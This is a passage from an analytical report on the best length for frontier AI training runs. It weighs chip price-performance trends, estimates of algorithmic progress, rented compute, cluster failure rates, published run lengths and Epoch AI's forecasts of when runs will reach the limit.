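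But needing a quarter of the chips doesn't cut the cost to a quarter if each chip is more expensive. If a Rubin chip costs twice as much as a Blackwell chip, the same budget buys a cluster only twice as fast, and the threshold rises to 18 months. The developer also can't be sure of the price in advance. Shilov reports that rising costs have already led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for the next financial year.

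Waiting for a new data centre usually fails the test because construction takes so long. xAI built Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days. A developer that had 25,000 H100s and could count on getting a cluster like Colossus in four months would do better to wait for it if its deadline were more than 5.3 months away. If construction took a more typical 18 months, waiting would be better only if the deadline were more than two years away. In its November 2026 figures, Epoch AI lists the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2, as equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. A developer that could use Colossus 2 now and had a firm promise of Hyperion in 14 months should still start at once on Colossus 2, unless its deadline were almost two years away or later.

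A developer that can move a run to new chips partway through no longer has to choose between starting now and waiting for them. Take the cluster that is four times as fast and arrives in six months, with a deadline in twelve. Measured in months of work on the present cluster, starting now and staying on it yields 12, waiting for the new one yields 24, and starting now and moving the run when the new one arrives yields 30. If only chips improve, moving the run beats waiting whatever the deadline, because the work done before the new cluster arrives is extra.

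Software progress strengthens the case for waiting. At the 2022 rate of 0.541 a year, six months of waiting improves the method by a factor of 1.31. In the example, the developer that waits gets 24 × 1.31, or about 31.4 months of effective work, slightly more than the 30 months of the developer that started early with the old method. The threshold for waiting is now 10.8 months, compared with 7.4 months for the same software gain without swapping chips. Swapping therefore makes starting at once right for deadlines a few months longer, but waiting can still be better for distant deadlines unless the developer can also bring the new method into the run.

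The loss from waiting is also smaller than the rule implies, because a developer always has experiments to run on the present cluster during those six months.

### Renting, and using the chips again

The basic model charges the chips' full price to one run, as the 2023 critique objected, so other uses of the chips affect the whole calculation. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The shares at MiniMax and Z.ai over similar periods were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest of the spending paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 together cost about as much as using all its research compute for five weeks.

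A developer with that much other work gives up chip-hours to a run, much as a renter buys them. Waiting to start then loses no working time, because the developer can use more chips for fewer hours. The best run is therefore as short as the developer can make it, on as many chips as it can use.

To see how strong the incentive is, suppose that the rent for a unit of computing falls at a rate of 0.281 a year and software improves at a rate of 0.541 a year. The developer spends its budget evenly over the run and fixes its method at the start. Under these assumptions, the ideal run would take place in the final instant before the deadline. The table shows how much effective compute the same budget buys in runs of realistic length.

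| Length of rented run | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% |
| 3 months | 84% |
| 6 months | 71% |
| 1 year | 51% |

A renter has a strong reason to avoid a year-long run, but shortening a run from three months to one month gains only 12 per cent and requires three times as many chips at once.

Those chips may not be available. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so renting all the rest would have increased its capacity only seven- to tenfold. Ordinary cloud services offer far fewer chips. Amazon lets customers reserve 512 for up to two weeks at first, and Google's limit is 1,024, according to Epoch AI's study of lead times. Large developers do rent chips (Epoch AI found that OpenAI owned no significant AI compute in 2024), but they need so many that they have to arrange for them well ahead.

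Rents don't reliably fall, either. *The Great GPU Shortage*, an April 2026 report by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes surging prices for H100s, which were several years old by then. A developer that had delayed its run until that spring in the hope of cheaper rents would have paid more. SemiAnalysis' price index tracks one-year contracts, and a customer on such a contract is in much the same position as an owner because it has paid for the whole year. A six-week run makes sense only if the customer has another use for the chips during the other 46 weeks.

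The last obstacle is that a run gets less efficient as it spreads over more chips. Some of this loss comes from breakdowns, which become more frequent in proportion to the number of chips. Douillard and colleagues simulated large clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. Their figures below show the share of time the chips spent on useful work under three ways of organising the run.

| Number of chips | Whole run stops at each failure | Run continues on the remaining chips | 16 independent groups |
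|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 99% |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 98% |
| 600,000 | 38% | 69% | 96% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 86% |

In the first column, sixteen times as many chips do only four times as much work. On the assumptions above, a renter who halves a three-month run to six weeks gains 9 per cent in effective compute per dollar. If that requires going from 150,000 chips to 300,000, useful time falls from 88 to 80 per cent (second column), which cancels the gain.

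These simulations assume less reliable hardware than the Llama 3 run had. That run was interrupted every three hours on 16,384 chips, or once per chip every 5.6 years. At that rate, the same losses would appear only on clusters more than five times as large, so the break-even point would be roughly 800,000 chips. Doubling from there would take more chips than any single site is known to hold. For smaller clusters, breakdowns are a minor reason not to spread a run over more chips, and the limited supply of chips in one place is a larger one.

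Douillard's account suggests that developers may be able to get around that too. Conventional training across eight data centres would need a connection of 198 gigabits per second, while the version with independent groups needs 0.84. If the method works for frontier models, a developer could do a short run on many chips spread across several sites and lose little to breakdowns.

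## How fast are chips and algorithms improving, and what limit follows?

The 14.6-month limit of 2022 was based on a chip trend that ended in 2021 and a software trend from image recognition. Researchers have since measured both rates again. They agree fairly closely about chips, but their estimates of software progress range from 1.6 times a year to 20 or more. The formula L = 1/g gives a limit of about 14 months if software improves 1.6 times a year and about 3.5 months if it improves 20 times.

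### Chips

In July 2025 Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI used the group's database of AI hardware to estimate that chip price-performance grows 1.35 times a year, with an interval of 1.25 to 1.47. The 2026 figure of 1.49 times a year since 2023 comes from a different method. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the combined peak speed of all the chips sold, across 24 chip models, by what buyers paid for them. The figure therefore rises when buyers move to a new generation, which may be long after the manufacturer announces it. Chips bought in 2024 were 23 per cent better value than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 were 91 per cent better value than those bought in 2024.

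This trend is somewhat uncertain because it is fitted to only twelve quarters, and its 90 per cent interval runs from 1.36 to 1.66. But a comparison over nine years gives the same rate. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much speed, an increase of 49 per cent a year.

The speeds come from specification sheets, and most of the prices are estimates from reported deals. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what the companies pay to have them made. On these figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much speed per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, though part of the gap is Nvidia's profit margin. A steady advantage like this doesn't change the best run length.

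If software improves threefold a year, the whole interval for chips moves the limit only between 7.5 and 8.5 months. The spurts matter more. At the 6 per cent pace of 2023 and early 2024 the formula gives 10.4 months, and at the later pace of a doubling each year it gives 6.7. (A developer that knows when its next chips will arrive should use the threshold rule for a single jump instead.)

### Where the threefold estimate comes from

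Software has no price list, so researchers have to infer its progress from finished models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. For each they had the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and a score for how well the model predicted the next token in standard collections of text. They began with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and its data:

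error = A / N^α + B / D^β

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the models. Both inputs are also allowed to improve with time, so in a model released t years after a reference date, each parameter counts as e^(at) parameters and each token as e^(bt) tokens. The fitted values of a and b capture the improvement that size and data can't explain. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the rate of software progress is a + b.

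By this measure, the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year that is usually rounded to threefold. The 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly reductions of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold.

The estimate covers only pretraining and stops in 2023. Models grew while methods improved, so the two effects are hard to separate. The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good software on any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result, perhaps making the estimated rate as much as nine times too fast. Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, has since acknowledged the critique.

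### Higher estimates from newer models

Studies of more recent models mostly find faster progress. One method is to pick a level of capability, list the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measure how quickly the compute falls. Aaron Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold fall in compute per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

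When there are few models at each level, a single release can greatly change the estimated rate of improvement. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would give a fivefold gain every month, or about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

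C = k × ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute brings, and b is the quality of the software. To measure k they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama, because the members of a family share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

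The estimate depends heavily on the model family. It is 4 times a year for Llama 2 alone and 20 for Llama 3.1, a difference the researchers couldn't explain, and their full range is 1 to 50. They also found that the capabilities of frontier models had improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, so an average over 2012 to 2023 may be out of date.

Some estimates of algorithmic progress appear to agree on a gain of about three or four times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, lists the eight-month halving time beside a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a threefold estimate from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). But that last estimate measures the falling cost of running finished models, so it is weak evidence of how much compute a later training run would save.

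Ho weighed most of this evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI. Ho's best guess was that algorithms improve about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times, counting both pretraining and post-training. Ho added that the numbers might change from one day to the next.

### Data, scale or new algorithms?

If algorithms became 10 times more efficient each year, six years of progress would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of a million. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. DeepSeek-V3 has several newer components, but they don't look like enough to save that much compute.

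One possible explanation is that some improvements help more in larger runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most single changes cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The main exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grew with the size of the run, from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one.

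Extended to the larger runs of 2023, these results imply a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year (2.23 in an earlier version of the paper). Measured in logarithms, 88 per cent of the gain comes from the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, both of which bring larger gains at larger scale. The paper extrapolates a very long way, from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 FLOP to runs of about 10^22.

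The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

Another way to remove the effect of scale is to hold it fixed. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants race to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a set level of error on eight H100 chips. The data and model size stay the same, so only better methods help. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), compared the records with the original GPT-2 and found a gain of about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026. Adding a rough allowance for better data and better use of it raised the rate to about 2.2x. The contest may overstate progress, since some of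 the winning tricks probably don't work on larger models.

Other researchers think better data explains most of the gains. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 but is far more capable. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Millidge based this view on experience and proposed testing it by training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute.

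Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran much the same experiment a year later. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models using the combinations, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 1.57 a year, or 15 over the six years, much less than the 44 that multiplying the two factors would give.

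Patel and Han warn that their models were tiny and the benchmarks easy. Small models have little capacity to spare, so clean data helps them more than it would help a frontier model. Strict filtering also leaves too little text for a very large run. Gundlach doubts that data quality explains so much. GPT-2's developers trained on the same text about ten times over, and training once on more text would have saved much of the compute. Gundlach estimates that data quality alone, for a dataset of the same size, gave a two- to fourfold gain over the whole period.

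Scale can't be the full explanation either. Ho notes that capabilities kept improving in the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does.

### Which gains come from waiting

The limit on run length depends on how much a developer gains by starting later with the same budget. Suppose all the measured software progress came from scale, so that larger runs were more efficient and the date made no difference. Effective compute would then depend only on training compute, so the starting date that maximized one would maximize the other. Software progress would not affect the limit, which would be 1/0.40 years, or 30 months.

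Algorithmic progress depends partly on new ideas like the transformer, which researchers had to invent before anyone could scale it up. A developer gained much more by waiting from 2016 to 2018 than by waiting from 2019 to 2021. Epoch AI estimated that the transformer alone was worth almost two years of average progress. If large innovations are this rare, a smooth rate describes them badly, and a developer can't plan a starting date around one that nobody has found yet.

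A run reads its data in sequence, so a developer could in principle switch to better text partway through, and better data is a reason to wait only if the developer must choose the whole dataset on the first day. Some data gains are also unavailable to a company training the most capable model yet. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Ho cites an early case, DistilBERT, that kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. This helps companies that are catching up, but a company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so Scher's rates of 16 or 60 are too high for it.

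Ho's figure of 10 is probably too high for this purpose as well, because it includes post-training. A developer chooses its post-training methods after pretraining ends and can use the best available then. Improvements in these methods are therefore a reason to keep post-training short or start it late, but not to delay pretraining.

The experiments probably err in the opposite direction, since they used tiny models and public training recipes. For a frontier pretraining run, it seems most defensible to assume that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.6 to 4 a year. With chips improving by a factor of 1.49 a year, that limits the run to roughly 7 to 14 months.

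### The limit at current rates

Emberson and Edelman (2025) estimated a limit of 8.6 months, the source of the often-quoted "about 9 months." They combined a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chips with a threefold yearly improvement in software, for which they gave an interval of 2 to 6. Epoch AI sampled from the uncertainty in both rates and got an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months for the limit.

Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from software. The limit ranges only from 8.1 to 9.1 months across the interval for chips, with software fixed at threefold, but from 5.7 to 12.1 months across the interval for software, with chips fixed at 1.35.

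The table repeats the calculation with chips at 1.49. The last three columns show how much effective compute a developer would get from a run of 3, 8 or 14 months, as a share of the most it could get with the same money and deadline.

| Software progress per year | Best run length | 3-month run | 8-month run | 14-month run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 months | 25% | 55% | 79% |
| 1.6 times | 13.8 months | 48% | 88% | over 99% |
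| 2 times | 11.0 months | 56% | 96% | 97% |
| 3 times | 8.0 months | 70% | 100% | 83% |
| 6 times | 5.5 months | 86% | 92% | 54% |
| 10 times | 4.4 months | 93% | 81% | 37% |
| 50 times | 2.8 months | over 99% | 44% | 9% |

A developer that doesn't know the rate of improvement loses little by planning a run of about eight months. If the rate is between 1.6 and 10 times a year, a run of that length yields at least 81 per cent of the best result. A 14-month run is much riskier, because it would lose almost two thirds of the possible compute at Ho's best guess of the rate. If the rate were 50 times a year, even eight months would be far too long.

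### With budgets that keep growing

These figures assume a fixed budget. When money keeps arriving and a developer can add chips during the run but not change its method, the swapping equation applies. With the cost of frontier runs growing 3.5 times a year (a rate of 1.25), chips at 0.40 and software at 1.10, it becomes

0.664 × L + 0.505 × (e^(1.652 × L) − 1) = 1

The left side is 0.98 at L = 0.50 and 1.006 at L = 0.51, so the solution is 0.508 years, or 6.1 months, compared with 10.2 months on the 2022 inputs. Growing budgets shorten the fixed-budget limit by about two months, from 8.0 to 6.1. The reduction is about three months (from 11.0 to 7.9) if software improves only twofold a year, and less than one month (from 4.4 to 3.7) if it improves tenfold.

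The 3.5 is somewhat too high for this equation, which uses the growth of spending on chips, because a run also costs more when it occupies the same chips for longer. Epoch AI counts longer training among the causes of growing training compute. Sevilla and colleagues noticed this overlap in 2022 but left it out because a few data points suggested the effect was small. Emberson and Edelman have since estimated that run lengths grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 gives a growth factor of 2.5 a year for spending on chips, which lengthens the best run from 6.1 to 6.5 months.

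## How long do real training runs last, and are they getting longer?

At current rates, the formula gives a maximum run length of about eight months, and the largest runs with a known length took about three months. But Epoch AI finds that runs have been getting longer, and if its fitted trend continues, frontier runs will reach that maximum in 2027. The forecast depends on which runs one counts and on how one interprets the fact that the largest known runs have not gotten longer since 2023.

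### Two measured trends

The slower trend is for notable models of every kind, including those for language, image recognition, speech, games, biology and robotics. Emberson (2024), in *The length of time spent training notable models is growing*, calculated that the length of their training runs has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. Emberson left out models fine-tuned from an existing base model.

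The faster trend, 1.4-fold growth a year since 2020, is for frontier models only. It comes from Emberson and Edelman's study for Epoch AI, which is also the source of the nine-month limit. They selected language models that were among the five largest by training compute when released, then dropped those without an estimated run length, which left 38. They fitted a straight line to the natural logarithm of run length against publication date. The line's slope is about 0.34 a year, which corresponds to 1.4-fold annual growth.

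To see how much the answer depended on particular models, they bootstrapped the fit by repeatedly drawing 38 models at random from the 38, allowing repeats, and fitting the line again each time. Ninety per cent of the slopes implied growth of between 1.3 and 1.5 times a year. This interval is narrow, but it accounts only for chance in which models are in the sample, not for mistakes in the run lengths. Because every refitted line is straight, the bootstrap also doesn't test whether growth was steady throughout.

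Most of the gap between 1.2 and 1.4 comes from the choice of models. The broad set mixes huge commercial runs with small projects that have no reason to take longer each year. Swift, a robotics system from 2023, trained in about 45 minutes, and a Google DeepMind weather model from 2025 took three days. Some early runs were also long. A language model at Johns Hopkins University took 21 days to train in 2010, and an image-recognition network at Google took 60 days in 2017.

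The frontier line is also steeper because it starts from a low point. It begins in 2020, close to GPT-3, which trained for only 15 days. That was short even then. Google's Meena chatbot, from four months earlier, trained for 30 days with about a third of the compute.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) also reports that run length grew 1.4-fold a year for the ten largest runs between 2019 and 2025. The figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI analysis, so it isn't independent confirmation.

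### The largest runs since 2023

The table shows ten runs from Epoch AI's list of run lengths. The last column divides training compute by length, which gives a rough idea of how fast each cluster was.

| Model | Developer | Published | Run length (days) | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI | Dec 2019 | 296 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^20 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^22 |
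| PaLM | Google | Apr 2022 | 64 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Mar 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute | Sep 2023 | 180 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^22 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | Dec 2023 | 100 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | Feb 2024 | 104 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | Nvidia | Jun 2024 | 92 | 1.8 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^23 |
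| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | Jul 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^23 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | Feb 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^24 |

Up to early 2023, the length of the largest runs almost doubled every year. GPT-3 took 15 days, Megatron-Turing NLG (a Microsoft and Nvidia model from October 2021) took 32, PaLM 64 and GPT-4 95. Each was the largest language run on the list when it came out.

Run length has hardly changed since then. The list has six runs above 10^25 FLOP, published between March 2023 and February 2025. All six lasted between 89 and 104 days, although the largest used 32 times as much compute as the smallest. Grok 3 would have taken six months instead of three if run lengths had grown 1.4-fold a year from GPT-4 onwards. xAI got the extra compute from a much faster cluster.

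The same pattern appears in a wider group, the 24 language models on the list that were published since 2020 and were among its five largest at the time. A line fitted to those 24 rises about 1.3-fold a year, at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. But the median length was 34 days for models from 2020 and 2021, 58 for 2022, 84 for 2023, and 90 for 2024 and early 2025. A line through only the six largest runs falls by about 5 per cent a year. Six runs are too few to establish a decline, but growth of 1.4-fold a year would be hard to miss over two years. The fitted trend describes 2020 to 2023 fairly well but fits the following two years poorly.

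Some of the regularity may come from guesswork. GPT-4's 95 days is the midpoint of a range of 90 to 100, and the figures for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 3 look rounded.

The two outliers in the table had much slower clusters. Falcon-180B's cluster did about as much computing per day as GPT-3's had three years earlier, but the model needed twelve times as much compute, so training took twelve times as long. Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 could have done the same job in nine days. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, is a different case because OpenAI kept changing the system during its ten months of training instead of starting over.

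Other long runs on the list were also small. DreamerV3, a game-playing system from DeepMind and the University of Toronto, trained for 272 days at an average speed of about 1 per cent of a single H100's peak. Amazon's AlexaTM 20B took 120 days and BLOOM, an open model from the BigScience project, took 117. Seven runs on the list lasted longer than 104 days, and none of them used more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers of very long runs have usually had few chips, and the extra months didn't put their models ahead of the frontier.

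### Runs disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Grok 3 is the most recent frontier run on the list. The most recent run of any kind is LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025 after 133 days of training. It used 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of Grok 3's total.

Developers outside the frontier group have since published some run lengths, or enough detail to work them out. Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Base-1, the base for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1, on 30 trillion tokens with 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips. In notes on Microsoft's models, Lockwood inferred the length from the company's report that the run spent 90 per cent of its time on useful work and lost 51 hours. If those 51 hours were the other 10 per cent, the whole run took about 510 hours, or 21 days.

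The token formula gives nearly the same answer. At six operations per active parameter per token, training 35 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Microsoft's chips each ran at about 20 per cent of their peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and the whole cluster delivered about 4.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed the job takes 18 days of uninterrupted computing, compared with 19 in Lockwood's reconstruction.

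The start-up Arcee AI trained Trinity Large, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) says the model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, with 13 billion parameters active for each. Arcee AI had budgeted for "just over 30 days" on the machines. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that training took 33 days and cost about $20 million. The technical report also describes several early attempts that went wrong, after which the team made six changes at once and started again. It isn't clear whether the 33 days include those attempts.

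*Open model, open metrics*, by the cloud company Lambda, describes a much smaller run. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo Hybrid, a model with 7 billion parameters, in seven days on Lambda's machines.

| Model | Chips | Tokens | Training compute by the token formula (FLOP) | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-1 | 8,192 GB200 | 30 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 21 days (inferred) |
| Trinity Large | 2,048 B300 | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 33 days |
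| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 512 B200 | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 7 days |

Microsoft used about 1.7 times as much compute as Falcon-180B and finished in about an eighth of the time. So models of that size no longer need the months-long runs of 2023, at least at a company with 8,000 current chips. But all three runs are much smaller than GPT-4's, so they are weak evidence about whether the largest runs have become longer since Grok 3.

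### Why the record is so thin

Even developers who release their weights seldom give a run length. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open-weight and open-source models, or groups of models, against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. Only two met the criterion for development duration, and only two met the one for the compute used in final training. The criteria are strict, and some reports lost the point because they gave chip-hours without explaining the method or which stage of training the hours covered. Readers can often turn chip-hours into a rough length, so two out of 41 is a low estimate of how many lengths they could recover. For example, Lockwood's figure of 3.76 million chip-hours for MAI-Base-1, divided by 8,192 chips, comes to 459 hours of useful work.

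The large companies have become more secretive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they make public, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The index changed its questions between the two years, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But at least one company, AI21 Labs, disclosed its model's training compute in 2024 and did not in 2025.

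Epoch AI therefore has to estimate the length of some training runs. Its preliminary analysis, *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, identified 42 frontier language models since 2020 but had both compute and run length for only 19 of them. The published study gives run lengths for 38 models, and some of those lengths are probably estimates.

The length of Grok 4's training run can be estimated only loosely. Epoch AI estimates that the model used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but the list of run lengths does not include it. Pilz and colleagues put the peak speed of xAI's Colossus cluster at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in March 2025. If xAI used the whole cluster at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, training took between 58 and 96 days. If the chips ran only at their average speed for Grok 3, it took 129 days. The highest figure would be close to the fitted trend, and the lowest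 would mean that xAI's runs were getting shorter.

Pilz and colleagues estimated how fast a cluster each large run had needed by dividing its training compute by its length and by an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent. Where nobody had published a length, they took one from a fitted trend in run lengths. That is reasonable for studying clusters, but the resulting cluster speeds can't be used to check the trend.

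Most published lengths also cover only pretraining. Microsoft followed its 21 days of pretraining with two further stages on more specialised text and longer passages. It then used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, combined them into one, and trained that model again. The newest pretraining data dates from March 2026 and the report from June, so pretraining the base model and all the later work on it probably took three months at most. By contrast, Sirovatka and colleagues had used most of their cluster time by the end of pretraining, which left time for only light post-training.

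The difference between pretraining time and total training time hardly mattered for GPT-3, but it could matter a lot for reasoning models, which depend on long stages of reinforcement learning. Even if pretraining has stayed at about three months since 2023, the time from the first step to the finished weights may have kept growing. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether it has.

### When would runs reach the limit?

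Epoch AI's study combined its trend in run length with its range of possible limits to estimate when frontier runs will be as long as the formula allows. It repeatedly sampled one bootstrapped trend line and one limit, and recorded the date when the line reached the limit. The median date was May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The estimate assumes that run lengths keep growing along the fitted line. That line rises 1.4-fold a year to 8.6 months in May 2027, which puts it at about four months in February 2025, when Grok 3 was released after a three-month run. For models released in December 2026, it implies runs of more than seven months. No developer has published a frontier run close to that long, though none has published a recent three-month run either. To grow from Grok 3's 90 days to the 8.6-month limit by May 2027, runs would have to lengthen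 1.6-fold a year, faster than the top of Epoch AI's interval.

Uncertainty about the limit matters almost as much. If the trend is exactly right, runs reached 6.1 months, the bottom of Epoch AI's interval for the limit, in May 2026, and will reach 14.2 months in November 2028. A limit of 7 to 14 months, which seems most defensible for pretraining, gives dates from October 2026 to October 2028.

The next table shows when training runs would reach each limit if their length had grown at a steady rate since February 2025. Its starting point for that date is the actual length of Grok 3's run instead of the fitted line.

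| Growth in run length per year | Limit of 6.1 months | Limit of 8.6 months | Limit of 14.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Feb 2029 | Dec 2030 | Sep 2033 |
| 1.3 times | Nov 2027 | Mar 2029 | Feb 2031 |
| 1.4 times | Apr 2027 | Apr 2028 | Oct 2029 |
| 1.5 times | Dec 2026 | Oct 2027 | Jan 2029 |

Moving the starting point to Grok 3 delays the central date by almost a year, to April 2028. Using the slower trend for all notable models delays it to the end of 2030.

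Epoch AI's preliminary analysis made a similar forecast with a different method and a limit of one year. Training compute for frontier models had been growing 4.8-fold a year, while the compute that the same clusters could have delivered in a full year had grown 3.2-fold annually. If both trends continued, a frontier run would need its cluster for a whole year by March 2029. Extending the published 1.4-fold trend in run length to twelve months gives May 2028, so the choice of method alone moves the date by ten months. With a limit of three years, the preliminary analysis gives 2031.

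All these dates assume that run lengths are still growing. If the largest runs stay at about three months, as they did from GPT-4 to Grok 3, they will never reach a limit of 8.6 months.

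## Do developers choose run lengths the way the model assumes?

The largest known runs last about three months, less than half of what the formula recommends at current rates. Either developers have good reasons to stop early, or they don't think about run length this way. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, the 2023 critique from Epoch AI's mentorship programme, tested the formula against past runs and found that most of the limits held, but the assumption about how developers choose run lengths did not.

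### The 2023 test

The test began with 746 runs from Epoch AI's databases, but only 95 were usable, mainly because developers had not published the lengths of the others. For each usable run, the critique identifies the chip, its release year and its price, and counts the full purchase price of the chips as the run's cost, as the model does. Google rents out its TPUs but doesn't sell them, so TPU runs are included in the results on length but not in those on cost.

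The longest of the 95 runs, from 2019, took 4,320 hours, or six months. The critique compared it with four limits on run length, calculated with a newer estimate of software progress than the 2022 report had used. The limit was 42.6 months with better chips alone, 10.0 months with better chips and software progress, 9.1 months with better chips and growing budgets, and 5.4 months with all three. Only the 5.4-month limit was shorter than the longest run.

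The other checks tested whether developers behave as the model assumes. If they wait for better chips, their runs should use recent ones. But the average run used a chip 2.54 years old, with about half the price-performance of the best one available. If they choose the length that gets the most compute per dollar, longer runs should not get much more for the money than shorter ones. But compute per dollar rose steeply with length, and length explained about 85 per cent of the variation among runs of more than 100 hours. And if a long run means settling for worse chips, chip quality should tend to fall with length among runs from the same year. That was true only in 2016, which had four runs.

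The author also emailed many AI researchers. Many did not answer, and many of those who did said they could not reveal anything. The most detailed replies came from the Discord server of EleutherAI, a collective that trains and publishes open models. Its members said researchers find progress too hard to predict to plan around it, partly because chips improve in large jumps. They also claimed that OpenAI lengthened GPT-4's training by changing hardware midway, and that a run can take longer when researchers switch to an unexpected new method.

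After about 50 hours of work, the author was more than 95 per cent confident that the model misdescribes past decisions and 85 per cent confident that it will misdescribe future ones.

### What the two findings prove

The finding about limits is weak evidence for the formula, a point conceded in the critique, because many other theories would also predict that no run lasts for years. Most of the 95 runs were small, and a small run would stay within almost any limit. The one apparent violation is weak evidence against the formula, because a six-month run loses only about half a per cent of the possible compute when the formula's best length is 5.4 months.

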